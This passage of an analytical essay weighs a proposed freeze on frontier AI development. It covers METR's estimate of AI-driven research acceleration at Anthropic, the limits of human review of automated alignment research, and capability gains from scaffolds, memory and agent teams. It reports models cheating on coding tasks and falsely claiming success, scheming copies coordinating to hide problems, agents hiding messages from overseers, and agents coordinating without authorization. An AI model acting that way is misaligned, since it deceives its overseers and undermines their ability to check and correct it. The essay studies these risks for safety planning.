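None of these experiments used nearly as much labor as a freeze could free up, but Anthropic's research does, with roughly 30,000 agents. METR studied their effect for 11 weeks, from August to October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team reviewed internal data on models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees.

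METR's main benchmark measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR calculated how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose after October 2025 and divided that by the earlier rate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR included models Anthropic never released, which it could date by when most Anthropic employees gained access.

In a single year, Anthropic made an estimated 1.9 years' worth of progress at the old rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup.

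The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Comparing the two periods assumes that a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as a point lower down, which depends on how task difficulty is distributed. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fit the data about equally well. According to Lorica, the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later speed-up.

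METR also drew on interviews and internal records, and its overall judgment is that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled. It would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3, according to a METR passage that thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders can't easily check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

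Anthropic had been more cautious, writing in its August risk report that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In September, it still saw no sustained twofold acceleration. But Brinsa reports that in the private version of the August report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from one of the indicators in that version.

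These statements conflict less than they seem to, because 1.9 is also below 2 and has a wide interval on both sides. The data also changed. Anthropic's technical report on its model Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

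METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On that estimate, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate, so AI multiplies the rate of progress by roughly 1.6. In informal polls in October, employees estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive at their own work, but METR treats these polls as very weak evidence.

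Still, the two figures give a rough check on how progress responds to labor. If AI multiplied research labor by 12 and progress by 1.6, the duplication exponent λ would be about 0.19. If it multiplied labor by four, as research staff estimated in March, λ would be about 0.34. Both values lie within the range of 0.10 to 0.44 implied by Forethought's interviews. At these values, moving all of Anthropic's agents to safety, which would multiply safety labor by about eight, would speed up safety research by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

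That calculation assumes alignment research responds to labor as capability research does. It also treats the whole gain as extra labor, though the company was also changing in other ways. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they try far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up.

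METR found no strong evidence that a shortage of experiment compute, data or new algorithms would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This finding is more hopeful than the arguments about bottlenecks, but METR is not confident in it, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

These results are hard to apply to a freeze, mainly because Anthropic's models kept improving as it ran more agents. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees estimated a twelvefold gain in October, double their estimate with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A freeze would rule out such gains from new models.

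## Can people tell whether the extra research is right?

A freeze could leave a developer with far more alignment research than its staff can read. When the freeze ends, somebody still has to decide whether the next model is safe to use, and the research helps only if people can tell which papers to believe.

### How a safety assessment could go wrong

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that automated research could convince a developer that a dangerous model is safe, even if no AI tries to sabotage the work. The authors are at the UK's AI Security Institute. Their argument runs roughly like this:

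1. AI agents and people together produce an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own.
2. Some of the work behind this estimate is hard to check, because it has no clear criteria for success and human judgment of it is systematically flawed.
3. Errors in AI research are likely to be harder to spot than errors in human research.
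4. Different pieces of evidence can share the same error, so together they may prove much less than they seem to.
5. Developers can't rely on trial and error, because a wrong assessment could lead them to deploy a scheming model.

The assessment has to be calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the models it gives a 5% chance of scheming are scheming. The paper describes a hypothetical series of increasingly capable models, each helping to assess the next. In a freeze, the same model would do the research throughout, but the developer would still need an assessment before moving to a more capable one.

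The second step is well supported. Researchers can't put a powerful model in charge of something important to see whether it acts against them, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on deliberately flawed models. They then have to judge how much the results reveal about the real danger. Carlsmith worries less about checking experimental work than about checking conceptual work, where people can only think and argue. But he agrees that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgment.

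The evidence for the third step is weaker. Training on human approval could teach a model to avoid only the mistakes people notice. AI can also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Bowkis and colleagues cite results on impossible coding tasks as evidence that current models make serious errors. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. However, people caught these errors, and Bowkis and colleagues concede that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. They also worry about arguments that humans can't follow, but this applies mainly to models far more capable than the ones a developer would freeze.

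For the fourth step, they imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance of scheming, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case all ten papers are worthless. The chance of scheming is then

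$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \approx 0.05$$

or about 50 times higher. A thousand more papers based on the same theory would still leave it at 5%. Only research that tests the theory itself, or doesn't need it, could reduce the chance further.

A commenter on the online summary of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* compares this to the pricing of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts had estimated correlations from a period when house prices only rose, and their models worked until prices fell, then all failed together.

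A freeze weakens the fifth step a little, because researchers would have more time to find mistakes before deploying anything new. But scientific errors can survive longer than any freeze that people are proposing. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that physicists once thought carried light. Michelson and Morley published their experiment in 1887, and Einstein's special relativity came 18 years later.

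Another commenter doubts that people would be so easily misled. People would know that AI research contains errors and trust it less, so millions of AI papers might change their minds only as much as thousands of human ones. At that ratio, 10,000 researcher-equivalents would produce about as much persuasive evidence as ten human researchers. This is much safer than false confidence, but it would waste nearly all the extra labor.

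### Ten copies checking the same paper

Copies of a model can check each other's work, but this helps less if they tend to miss the same errors. Suppose a paper contains a serious error, and each checker has a 20% chance of missing it. If ten checkers are independent, the chance that they all miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they share a blind spot that accounts for every miss, the chance is still 20%.

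Copies of one model are probably somewhere in between. Let *b* be the share of errors that no copy can see, and let *r* be each copy's chance of missing any other error. Then *n* copies all miss an error with probability

$$b + (1-b)\,r^n$$

The table keeps each copy's overall miss rate at 20%.

| Errors that no copy can see | Missed by one copy | Missed by three copies | Missed by ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|
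| None | 20% | 0.8% | 0.00001% |
| 5% | 20% | 5.4% | 5% |
| 10% | 20% | 10.1% | 10% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

When copies of a model share even a small blind spot, three copies reviewing papers catch almost as many errors as ten thousand. If 1,000 out of 10,000 papers have a serious error and every copy misses the same 5% of those errors, 50 bad papers get through. With twice as many papers and the same error rate, 100 would get through.

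Different kinds of checkers would help more. If a human reviewer caught 80% of the errors that the copies missed, the final miss rate in the second row would fall from 5% to 1%. The human might do worse than that, though, if training has led the model to make mistakes that people overlook. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how closely copies' errors match, so we can't tell from their paper which row is right.

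### How much can people review?

The number of people a developer needs to review its AI research is

$$\text{reviewers} = \text{researcher-equivalents} \times \frac{\text{time to review a result}}{\text{time to produce it}}$$

Suppose 10,000 researcher-equivalents of AI labor each take six months, or 120 working days, to produce a result. The developer would need about 170 full-time human reviewers if each review takes two days, or about 830 if a thorough check takes ten. In a field of 1,000 people, 830 reviewers would be most of the field, and doubling the AI labor would require more reviewers than the field has people.

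Software companies are already facing this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The measure was pull requests, proposed code changes that a colleague usually reviews. By April 2026, the average active developer was writing 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold.

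| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The company in effect kept up with the growth in pull requests by reading a smaller share of them. The typical reviewer commented on about three a month both before and after the change, while the number they approved without comment doubled. If the percentages and the growth in volume are measured from the same starting point, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

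This caused no obvious harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and merged AI-written code was not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. But He and colleagues warn that these measures can miss defects and code that is hard to maintain. They also studied only one company, which gave its engineers unlimited AI tools. Their main estimate is that AI use raised a developer's output 1.46-fold. This is less than the raw increase because output was also growing across the company.

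AI reviewers don't seem to solve the problem of having too much to review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based partly on interviews with developers, finds no support for the claim that they do. Its data are correlational, though, and the interviews suggest that teams may adopt AI review because they already have too much to read.

A much larger study shows that AI tools can increase coding activity far more than they increase finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. With the full range of AI tools, developers made 180% more commits, which are small recorded changes to code. They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases. The researchers also found more new apps across four app marketplaces, but no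 increase in total use.

They attribute the shrinking gains to human work that AI doesn't replace, such as reviewing changes and launching products. They estimate that AI output can substitute for that work with an elasticity of 0.25, well below the 0.61 that Tadepalli borrowed for research. In Tadepalli's model, if AI could do 80% of the tasks, an elasticity of 0.25 would limit research output to about 8.5 times what people produce alone, compared with 62 times at 0.61. At 0.25, ten units of AI labor per unit of human labor would already raise output to 7.9 times what people produce alone.

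Software is an imperfect guide to alignment. Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply to other fields, and they infer the human bottleneck from the pattern of output instead of observing reviewers. A safety team can leave results unread until someone has time, while a software company wants to ship its product. But reviewing less of the work is much more dangerous in alignment. Software has tests, users who complain and an easy way to undo a bad change, while an error in the final alignment assessment may stay hidden until a model does serious harm.

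### Making the checking easier

Checking a result is often much easier than producing it. An agent may try 150 training methods before it finds a good one, but a reviewer only needs to rerun that one. Carlsmith argues that anyone who thinks people could eventually solve alignment by themselves must also think people can recognize a solution. But we usually have good reason to believe that a human colleague is honestly trying, and we may not have it for an AI. A manager's checks may catch accidental bugs in an employee's code but miss bugs the employee has hidden. Reviewers therefore need evidence about the AI that did the work as well as about the work itself.

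Copies can do much of the preparation. One contributor to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* has been building a system in which each project has a hypothesis written in advance and a script that repeats the experiment in one click. The system also shows which projects use the same dataset, so people can trace a flaw in the data to every project it affects. A second agent could try to disprove each result. The contributor hasn't yet found a version useful enough to replace their normal way of working.

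Shared blind spots affect replication less than they affect criticism, because an experiment's result doesn't depend on the checker's opinion. But replication can't establish that the experiment measured the right thing. An engineer in the same discussion suggests listing the situations that matter and measuring how many the tests have covered, which would replace part of the judgment with a count. This would help least when a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result.

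Bowkis and colleagues suggest reducing the amount people have to read. An agent would periodically run a few new studies designed to capture the findings of a large body of research. To score them, a second agent would try to predict the conclusions of the original papers from the new studies alone. Reviewers could examine this small set of papers closely, but they would still depend on the agents to preserve the important evidence, including any evidence that the main conclusion was wrong.

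Researchers can also measure how good the checkers are. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. If the checkers caught all 300 errors in a representative sample, we could be about 95% confident that they miss fewer than 1% of errors like these. The test wouldn't measure how well they catch kinds of errors that nobody thought to plant.

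This kind of testing would work especially well in a freeze. When developers release a new model every few months, measurements of the old one soon go out of date. A frozen model's strengths and weaknesses would change less, so reviewers could spend months learning where to trust it. They could also test it on human research completed after its training data ended. Each month of a freeze would add problems with known answers that the model hadn't seen, as long as testers kept those answers out of its tools and notes.

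### What else could go wrong

Bad evaluation is one of several ways that automated alignment research could fail. Carlsmith focuses on reaching an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), meaning AI that can safely do every kind of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. A developer might never get there because:

- its models aren't capable enough
- it has too few examples of good alignment research to train them on, or doesn't put in the tedious work of adapting them to the field
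- it can't evaluate their work, so they flatter its biases, cheat on its tests or produce papers that nobody knows how to judge
- the models are scheming, and deliberately sabotage the research or withhold their best work

Even with such AI, the developer might not devote enough time, staff or computing power to the problem. Even unlimited research at the level of top human experts might not be enough.

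A freeze would ease the shortage of time, but it wouldn't help if the model isn't capable enough. Copies of a model share its weaknesses, and if the model were scheming, thousands of copies might coordinate to hide the same problem. Reviewers would then have to catch errors that a capable opponent had designed to escape them.

Carlsmith sees evaluation as a problem for capability research too, so companies have a commercial reason to work on it. But mistakes in capability research usually do less damage. A developer can try again if an agent's bad advice ruins a training run, but it might not get another chance after relying on a bad safety assessment.

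### Letting AI make the judgment

People may eventually have to rely on AI judgments that they can't check. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt considers letting AI do almost all the work of building and aligning its successors, managing other risks and making strategic decisions. He argues that as AI becomes more capable, developers who insist on making these decisions themselves will fall behind, and precautions designed for untrusted AI will stop working.

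Greenblatt would hand over these decisions when AI is only slightly more capable than the job requires, because weaker models are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. They don't need to be perfect at first, provided they are aligned and wise enough to make each generation of successors better than the last. He is fairly confident that this self-improving process is possible, but unsure how hard it would be to start. He guesses that if it started well, there would be more than a 90% chance that the AI could manage the risks with only a small lead, such as a month, over outside threats.

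That estimate depends on the good start, and people would have to judge whether they had achieved it. The AI would need to do well at the kind of open-ended work that people find hardest to check. Greenblatt also mostly sets aside scheming, which he expects other methods to handle.

If there is no way to get more time, he thinks deferring to AI in a hurry is probably the best option. But he considers the risks huge and would much prefer more time for safety work first. A freeze could give developers some of that time, which they could use to hand over decisions gradually. For example, they might let copies of the model judge replications while people still decided when to build the next model.

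## Do tools, memory and teamwork make a frozen model more capable?

Reviewers would learn a lot about a frozen model from months of testing, but the weights are only part of the system that does the research. Changing the scaffold, the software around the weights, can make a bigger difference than switching to a new model. ARC Prize, which makes the ARC-AGI-3 test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another on the same day in September 2026.

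ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the goal and the rules. The score depends partly on how few actions the player takes compared with people. With ARC Prize's standard scaffold, or "harness", Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other scaffold, the Provider Adapter, also kept the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and used OpenAI's method of condensing a long record.

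OpenAI had explained why this matters in July, after an earlier model did badly, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the record instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens.

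Astra's results show the same pattern at every level of thinking effort:

| Thinking effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different rows, but the gap at maximum effort is still 36 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no thinking than with the standard scaffold and maximum thinking. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

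ARC Prize treats only the standard scores as comparable across models, because those tests give every model the same minimal interface. The adapter uses features that a provider built for its own models, so comparing an adapter score with another model's standard score doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the software. TNW admits that it made this mistake in its launch coverage when it compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%.

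Regulators enforcing a freeze would also need scores from the developer's own scaffold, because they would want to know what the developer's system can do. If they tested Astra with the standard scaffold and OpenAI then used its own, capability would seem to jump by 36 points. But OpenAI already used these settings in its products, so the jump would mostly reflect a baseline that was too low. The adapter scores have a different problem, because the model has nearly maxed out the test and there is little room left to measure further gains.

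### Thinking, tools, memory and teams

Extra thinking lets the model keep intermediate results and gives it a chance to notice mistakes. Between low and maximum effort, Astra gained 45 points with the standard scaffold but less than one with the adapter, probably because the adapter meant it no longer had to use its thinking to recover earlier results.

Tools let a model offload steps it does slowly or unreliably. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a scaffold where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It then wrote others to handle combat and moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together.

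Memory lets a copy use what earlier copies learned. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026) describes a common method. After a batch of tasks, the model reads the records of its own attempts and writes short lessons into a playbook. It judges which lessons help, and later copies receive the playbook with their tasks. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes an early example, an agent called Voyager that played Minecraft using GPT-4 with fixed weights. Voyager saved each working program to a library, reused it later, and discovered 3.3 times as many kinds of item as the systems it was compared with.

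A skill library can also make a model perform worse. In *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter model did worse with a library than without one until the researchers fine-tuned it. *SkillEvolBench* (2026) finds that updating the library more often doesn't reliably help either, since models can fill it with details that mattered in only one task. With more frequent updates, GPT-5.2-Codex improved on some measures, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost much of its earlier gain on others.

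Teams add ability by trying several approaches at once and sharing what works. In their experiment with teams of ten, Wang and colleagues also compared teams of Qwen3.8-27B agents with a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A Qwen team cost about as much as one or two GPT-5.6 Sol agents, and at equal cost the Qwen teams did better on four of eight tasks. On the hard task in formal mathematics, the best of eight Qwen teams scored 52.0, compared with 47.9 for the best of five GPT-5.6 Sol agents. A freeze on the strongest single model could therefore still let developers match that model on some tasks by running many weaker ones.

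Dangerous skills can improve in the same way. One of the tasks was to develop a browser exploit, scored on a 16-point scale. A lone agent averaged 3.75 and a team of ten averaged 5.40.

Some of these gains may come from the extra computing rather than from how the agents are organized. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team made up of a planner, an executor and a critic. Both had the same budget of model calls for improving their instructions. On household tasks in a text-based world, the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%, a difference well within chance. The team also used 1.8 times as many calls per task. The model had only 7 billion weights and may have been too small to play three distinct roles.

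Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* that teams beat single agents on long programming tasks but cost three to seven times as much. That may be a poor deal for a developer buying research, but from a regulator's point of view the system can still do more, whether the gain comes from organizing agents into teams or from the extra computing.

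### A record from one independent researcher

It doesn't take a large company to build a scaffold that beats the leading models. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, describes a system that he built on his own from three existing models. ARC-AGI-2 is an earlier test in the same series, in which a solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. Land's system works like this:

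1. The models produce up to 29 candidate answers. They work from text for some, from a slightly distorted picture of the grids for others, and for the rest they write a program.
2. Three copies of GPT-5.2 each read all the candidates' reasoning and choose the two best answers.
3. A first choice gets two points and a second choice gets one. The system submits the two answers with the most points, since the test allows two guesses.

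In February 2026, ARC Prize announced a verified score of 72.9% for Land's system, then the highest on its leaderboard. The best single model, GPT-5.2 Pro, had 54.2%. The entry just below it, at 54.0%, was listed under Gemini 3 Pro but was also a scaffolded system, built by the company Poetiq. GPT-5.2 at its highest ordinary setting scored 52.9% at $1.90 a task, so Land's system scored 20 points higher for about 20 times the cost.

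The judges were useful because most of the candidates on the hardest puzzles were wrong in the same way. On the public version of the test, the system solved seven more of the 167 puzzle instances when judges read the full reasoning than when it took the most common answer. The judging accounted for only 13% of the system's total cost.

Land expects the gap between systems like his and the best single model to narrow as models improve. In a freeze, no new model would overtake the scaffold, and engineers who could no longer train bigger models would have more reason to work on scaffolds.

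Adding components doesn't always help, though. In ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026), one entry had its best run with all of its extra components switched off.

### What is a scaffold worth in training compute?

An 18-point gain on one test is hard to compare with a better score on another. In 2023, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit. Suppose a model trained with an amount of compute *C* reaches a certain score with the help of some technique, and a model without the technique would need *C′* to reach the same score. Then

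$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

LATS, an agent that explores many possible solutions and learns from failed ones, did better on a programming test with GPT-3.5 than GPT-4 did with ordinary prompting. One study estimates that GPT-4 took about ten times as much compute to train, so LATS improved GPT-3.5's performance on the test by more than a tenfold increase in training compute would have. Most of the techniques in the study had gains equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and many had gains equivalent to more than a twentyfold increase.

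Several of those involved some fine-tuning, usually for less than 1% of the original training compute, which a freeze on weights would forbid. The ones in this table leave the weights alone:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Increase in inference cost |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the model a few solved examples | Over 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking it to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | 10 times |
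| The LATS agent | Over 10 on a programming test | About 80 times |
| Drawing a million candidate programs in place of a thousand | Over 100 on a coding test | About 1,000 times |

Greenblatt estimates that effective compute has been growing about 15-fold a year. At that rate, a 5-fold gain would equal about seven months of progress and a 20-fold gain about thirteen. A new scaffold could then offset a six-month freeze, at least on the tasks it suits.

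Davidson and colleagues themselves caution against relying too much on these numbers. They ran no experiments of their own and took scores from other papers, whose authors had reason to pick flattering tests. A huge gain can also just mean that extra training barely helps on that test. For step-by-step reasoning, data from a different set of models gave a much lower figure. Davidson and colleagues also expect diminishing returns when developers combine techniques, so two tenfold gains on the same task probably don't make a hundredfold gain.

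Modern models have step-by-step reasoning built in, so models frozen now wouldn't get that gain again. The gains that matter for a freeze are the ones people have yet to find, and nobody has a good way to estimate them. Davidson and colleagues noticed that larger models often benefit more from techniques like step-by-step reasoning than smaller ones do, which suggests that models frozen later might gain more from new scaffolds.

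### The library that copies build

The hardest case for a freeze is one where the system improves by doing its intended work. Suppose thousands of copies do alignment research for six months and save everything useful, including papers, failed experiments, code and advice for later copies. They would then be much better alignment researchers than when they started, which could be seen as either scientific progress or capability creep.

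*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* describes a small version of this. Every attempt started in a fresh session, and an agent's only record of its earlier attempts was a memory file. Agents also attached their code to forum posts so that others could extend it instead of starting over.

A freeze is meant to limit what AI systems can do, and for that purpose it makes no difference whether an ability is stored in the model's weights or in a folder. This holds even though one can argue that using tools and notes is ordinary science, since a physicist also achieves more with a library and nobody thinks the books have improved her brain.

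The library is meant to make copies better at alignment, so that improvement can't be a violation. It is more useful to ask whether the library also makes them better at other things. A finding that some training method reduces flattery in small models is of little use elsewhere. Code that runs fine-tuning experiments twice as fast would help anyone who trains models, including the people building the next model. Advice on how to plan a month-long project or recover from a mistake would help with almost any task, including hacking.

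Testers could measure this directly by giving the frozen model two sets of new tasks, one in alignment and one outside it, each with and without the library. If *V* is the average success rate, then for each set

$$\text{gain from the library} = V(\text{with library}) - V(\text{without library})$$

Suppose success on alignment tasks rises from 30% to 50%. If success on other tasks stays at 40%, that looks like scientific progress. If success on other tasks also rises, from 40% to 55%, the system has become more capable in a way that a freeze is meant to prevent. The result will often fall between these two cases, because alignment research shares so many skills with other AI research.

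*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) suggests similar tests for robots, in which researchers remove a robot's skill library to see what it contributed or use a fixed snapshot of its accumulated knowledge. In alignment research, removing one part of the library at a time could show which parts cause the gains outside alignment, and the developer could then restrict only those.

Periodically erasing the whole library would be simpler, but it would destroy much of the benefit. In the alignment study, agents seemed to do worse without their shared forum or literature survey, even though runs lasted two days at most and shared knowledge had little time to build up.

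Over months the loss could be much larger. Say the library makes copies 3% more productive each week. After 26 weeks they would be 2.2 times as productive as at the start, but if the developer wiped the library every four weeks, the copies would never exceed 1.13 times their starting productivity. Projects with many dependent steps would suffer most, because copies with fixed weights have nowhere else to store what they learn.

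Partitioning the library would probably have smaller downsides. Each team could keep its own project's notes, and people could review finished papers and code before passing them between projects. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, small separate teams did better than one big team, so some separation might even improve the research. But partitioning would slow the spread of useful ideas between fields and add work for reviewers, who already have too much to read.

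A developer could also erase the copies' private playbooks and keep the papers. The copies would lose some general know-how, and people could read everything that remained. But the copies could also learn general skills from a good paper, so the developer would still have to test the system.

### Finnveden on crowds of weaker models

If capability rises during a freeze, it may be better for the gains to come from how models are organized than from smarter individual models. Finnveden argues for something like this in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*.

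By his token estimates, a developer's chips can generate far more tokens each second than there are human AI researchers. If each token were worth a second of a researcher's time, AI would already be doing nearly all of the research. So when AI first contributes more than people do, each token must be worth much less than that, and the system must get its results by thinking for a long time, splitting up tasks, or producing many answers and picking one. This fits evidence from OpenAI in 2026, which suggests that an agent needs several days to match one researcher-day.

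A person reading what any one of these copies writes would rarely find a leap of thought that no human could have made. Finnveden concludes that AI will be "more alignable at a fixed level of productivity" than if a few brilliant models produced the same output.

He makes an exception for groups that developers train end to end, by adjusting the weights of all the copies together based on the group's results. Such training could teach copies to exchange strings of numbers that people can't read, or to hide messages in ordinary English. He thinks some advantages would remain, partly because large groups are so expensive to run that developers couldn't train them this way for long. A freeze on weights would rule out end-to-end training, but a cap on training compute might not.

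Notes may be hard to read even without such training. Astra kept track of ARC-AGI-3 games in its own shorthand, with entries like "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". ARC Prize could work out what these meant, but it couldn't see the private reasoning that the adapter preserved. Finnveden also accepts that people may fail to follow AI reasoning on topics where AI is much better than they are.

A supervisor can also understand each agent but lose track of what the group is doing. In 2026, large groups of agents have coordinated in ways nobody authorized.

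### Testing the system or limiting it

The first step is to test the whole system, not just the model. In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), Richard Ngo argued that cooperating agents will exceed the abilities of any one of them, so it may be useful to think of the group as a single AI. Davidson and colleagues recommend that testers use the best techniques available, treat the result as a lower bound, and leave a safety buffer below the level they consider dangerous. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed even if the model succeeded in only 10% of attempts.

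In a freeze, this would mean testing the model with its tools, its library and its usual team. Testing costs little compared with running a frozen workforce, since none of Astra's runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost more than $50,000. But a test of ten agents may not reveal what ten thousand can do, and testing ten thousand creates some of the danger that testers want to avoid.

One test at the start wouldn't be enough, because the library and the scaffold keep changing. How often to retest depends on the buffer between the system's starting score and the limit. Suppose the buffer is three points on Epoch's index and the system gains one point a month. Epoch's estimate for a single model can be off by about two points either way, which leaves a margin of one point, so testers would need to retest every month. They should also retest whenever the developer makes a major change to the scaffold.

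Limits on memory or team size are cruder, but they work even if the tests miss something. A strict limit on memory takes away the accumulated knowledge that makes a long freeze worthwhile. A limit on team size, by contrast, could have almost no downside for some kinds of work, because the largest teams that Wang and colleagues tried did worse than somewhat smaller ones.

Projects that divide neatly into parts could lose more. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that writes programs and proves them correct by splitting each problem into subgoals for several agents. Giving one team more computing worked better than starting a second team until the budget reached about 1,200 model calls. When agents worked in sequence, that advantage ended at about 22 calls.

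According to *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), one reason big teams struggle is that agents lose information when they compress what they know into messages. Better software could reduce this loss, so a team size that is harmless at the start of a freeze might not stay harmless. A team of ten already did better than a lone agent on the browser exploit, so a limit of ten would do more to prevent mass coordination than to hold capability fixed.

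None of this covers what outsiders do with the model. Land needed only the access any customer can buy. Davidson and colleagues warn that many people could improve a frontier model cheaply in ways its developer didn't expect, and they suggest that developers monitor how customers use a model and block risky additions. Developers can't do this with a model whose weights anyone can download, so its safety buffer would have to allow for any scaffold people might invent during the freeze.

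## Does alignment work itself raise capability?

Some alignment techniques make a model better at almost everything, so a developer could strictly limit its scaffolds and still finish a freeze with a more capable system. The size of this effect varies a lot between techniques, and there is little direct evidence about it for several important ones.

### What raters preferred in 2022

The best-known example is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI's alignment team trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

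1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these examples.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. The team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the first model's weights to make answers with high predicted scores more likely.

Contractors then compared models' answers to prompts from customers whose data the team had kept out of training. They preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Assuming two operations per weight, the smaller model needs about 1/135 as much computing for each token.

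This shows that the small model was more useful to someone who types a request and accepts the first response. GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet, and a likely continuation of a request isn't always an answer to it. The training also made the model more truthful. On tasks based on a supplied text, InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

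The small model's result doesn't show that it had more underlying ability. Ouyang and colleagues note that GPT-3 could do many of the same tasks with more careful prompting. Between the two full-size models, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, but only 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), models had to remove offensive words from a sentence, a task with a right answer. Success depended much more on model size than on fine-tuning. An InstructGPT model of about 1.3 billion weights succeeded 2.5% of the time, and the small GPT-3 succeeded 1.1% of the time. The largest InstructGPT managed 35.6%, and the largest GPT-3 managed 38.5%.

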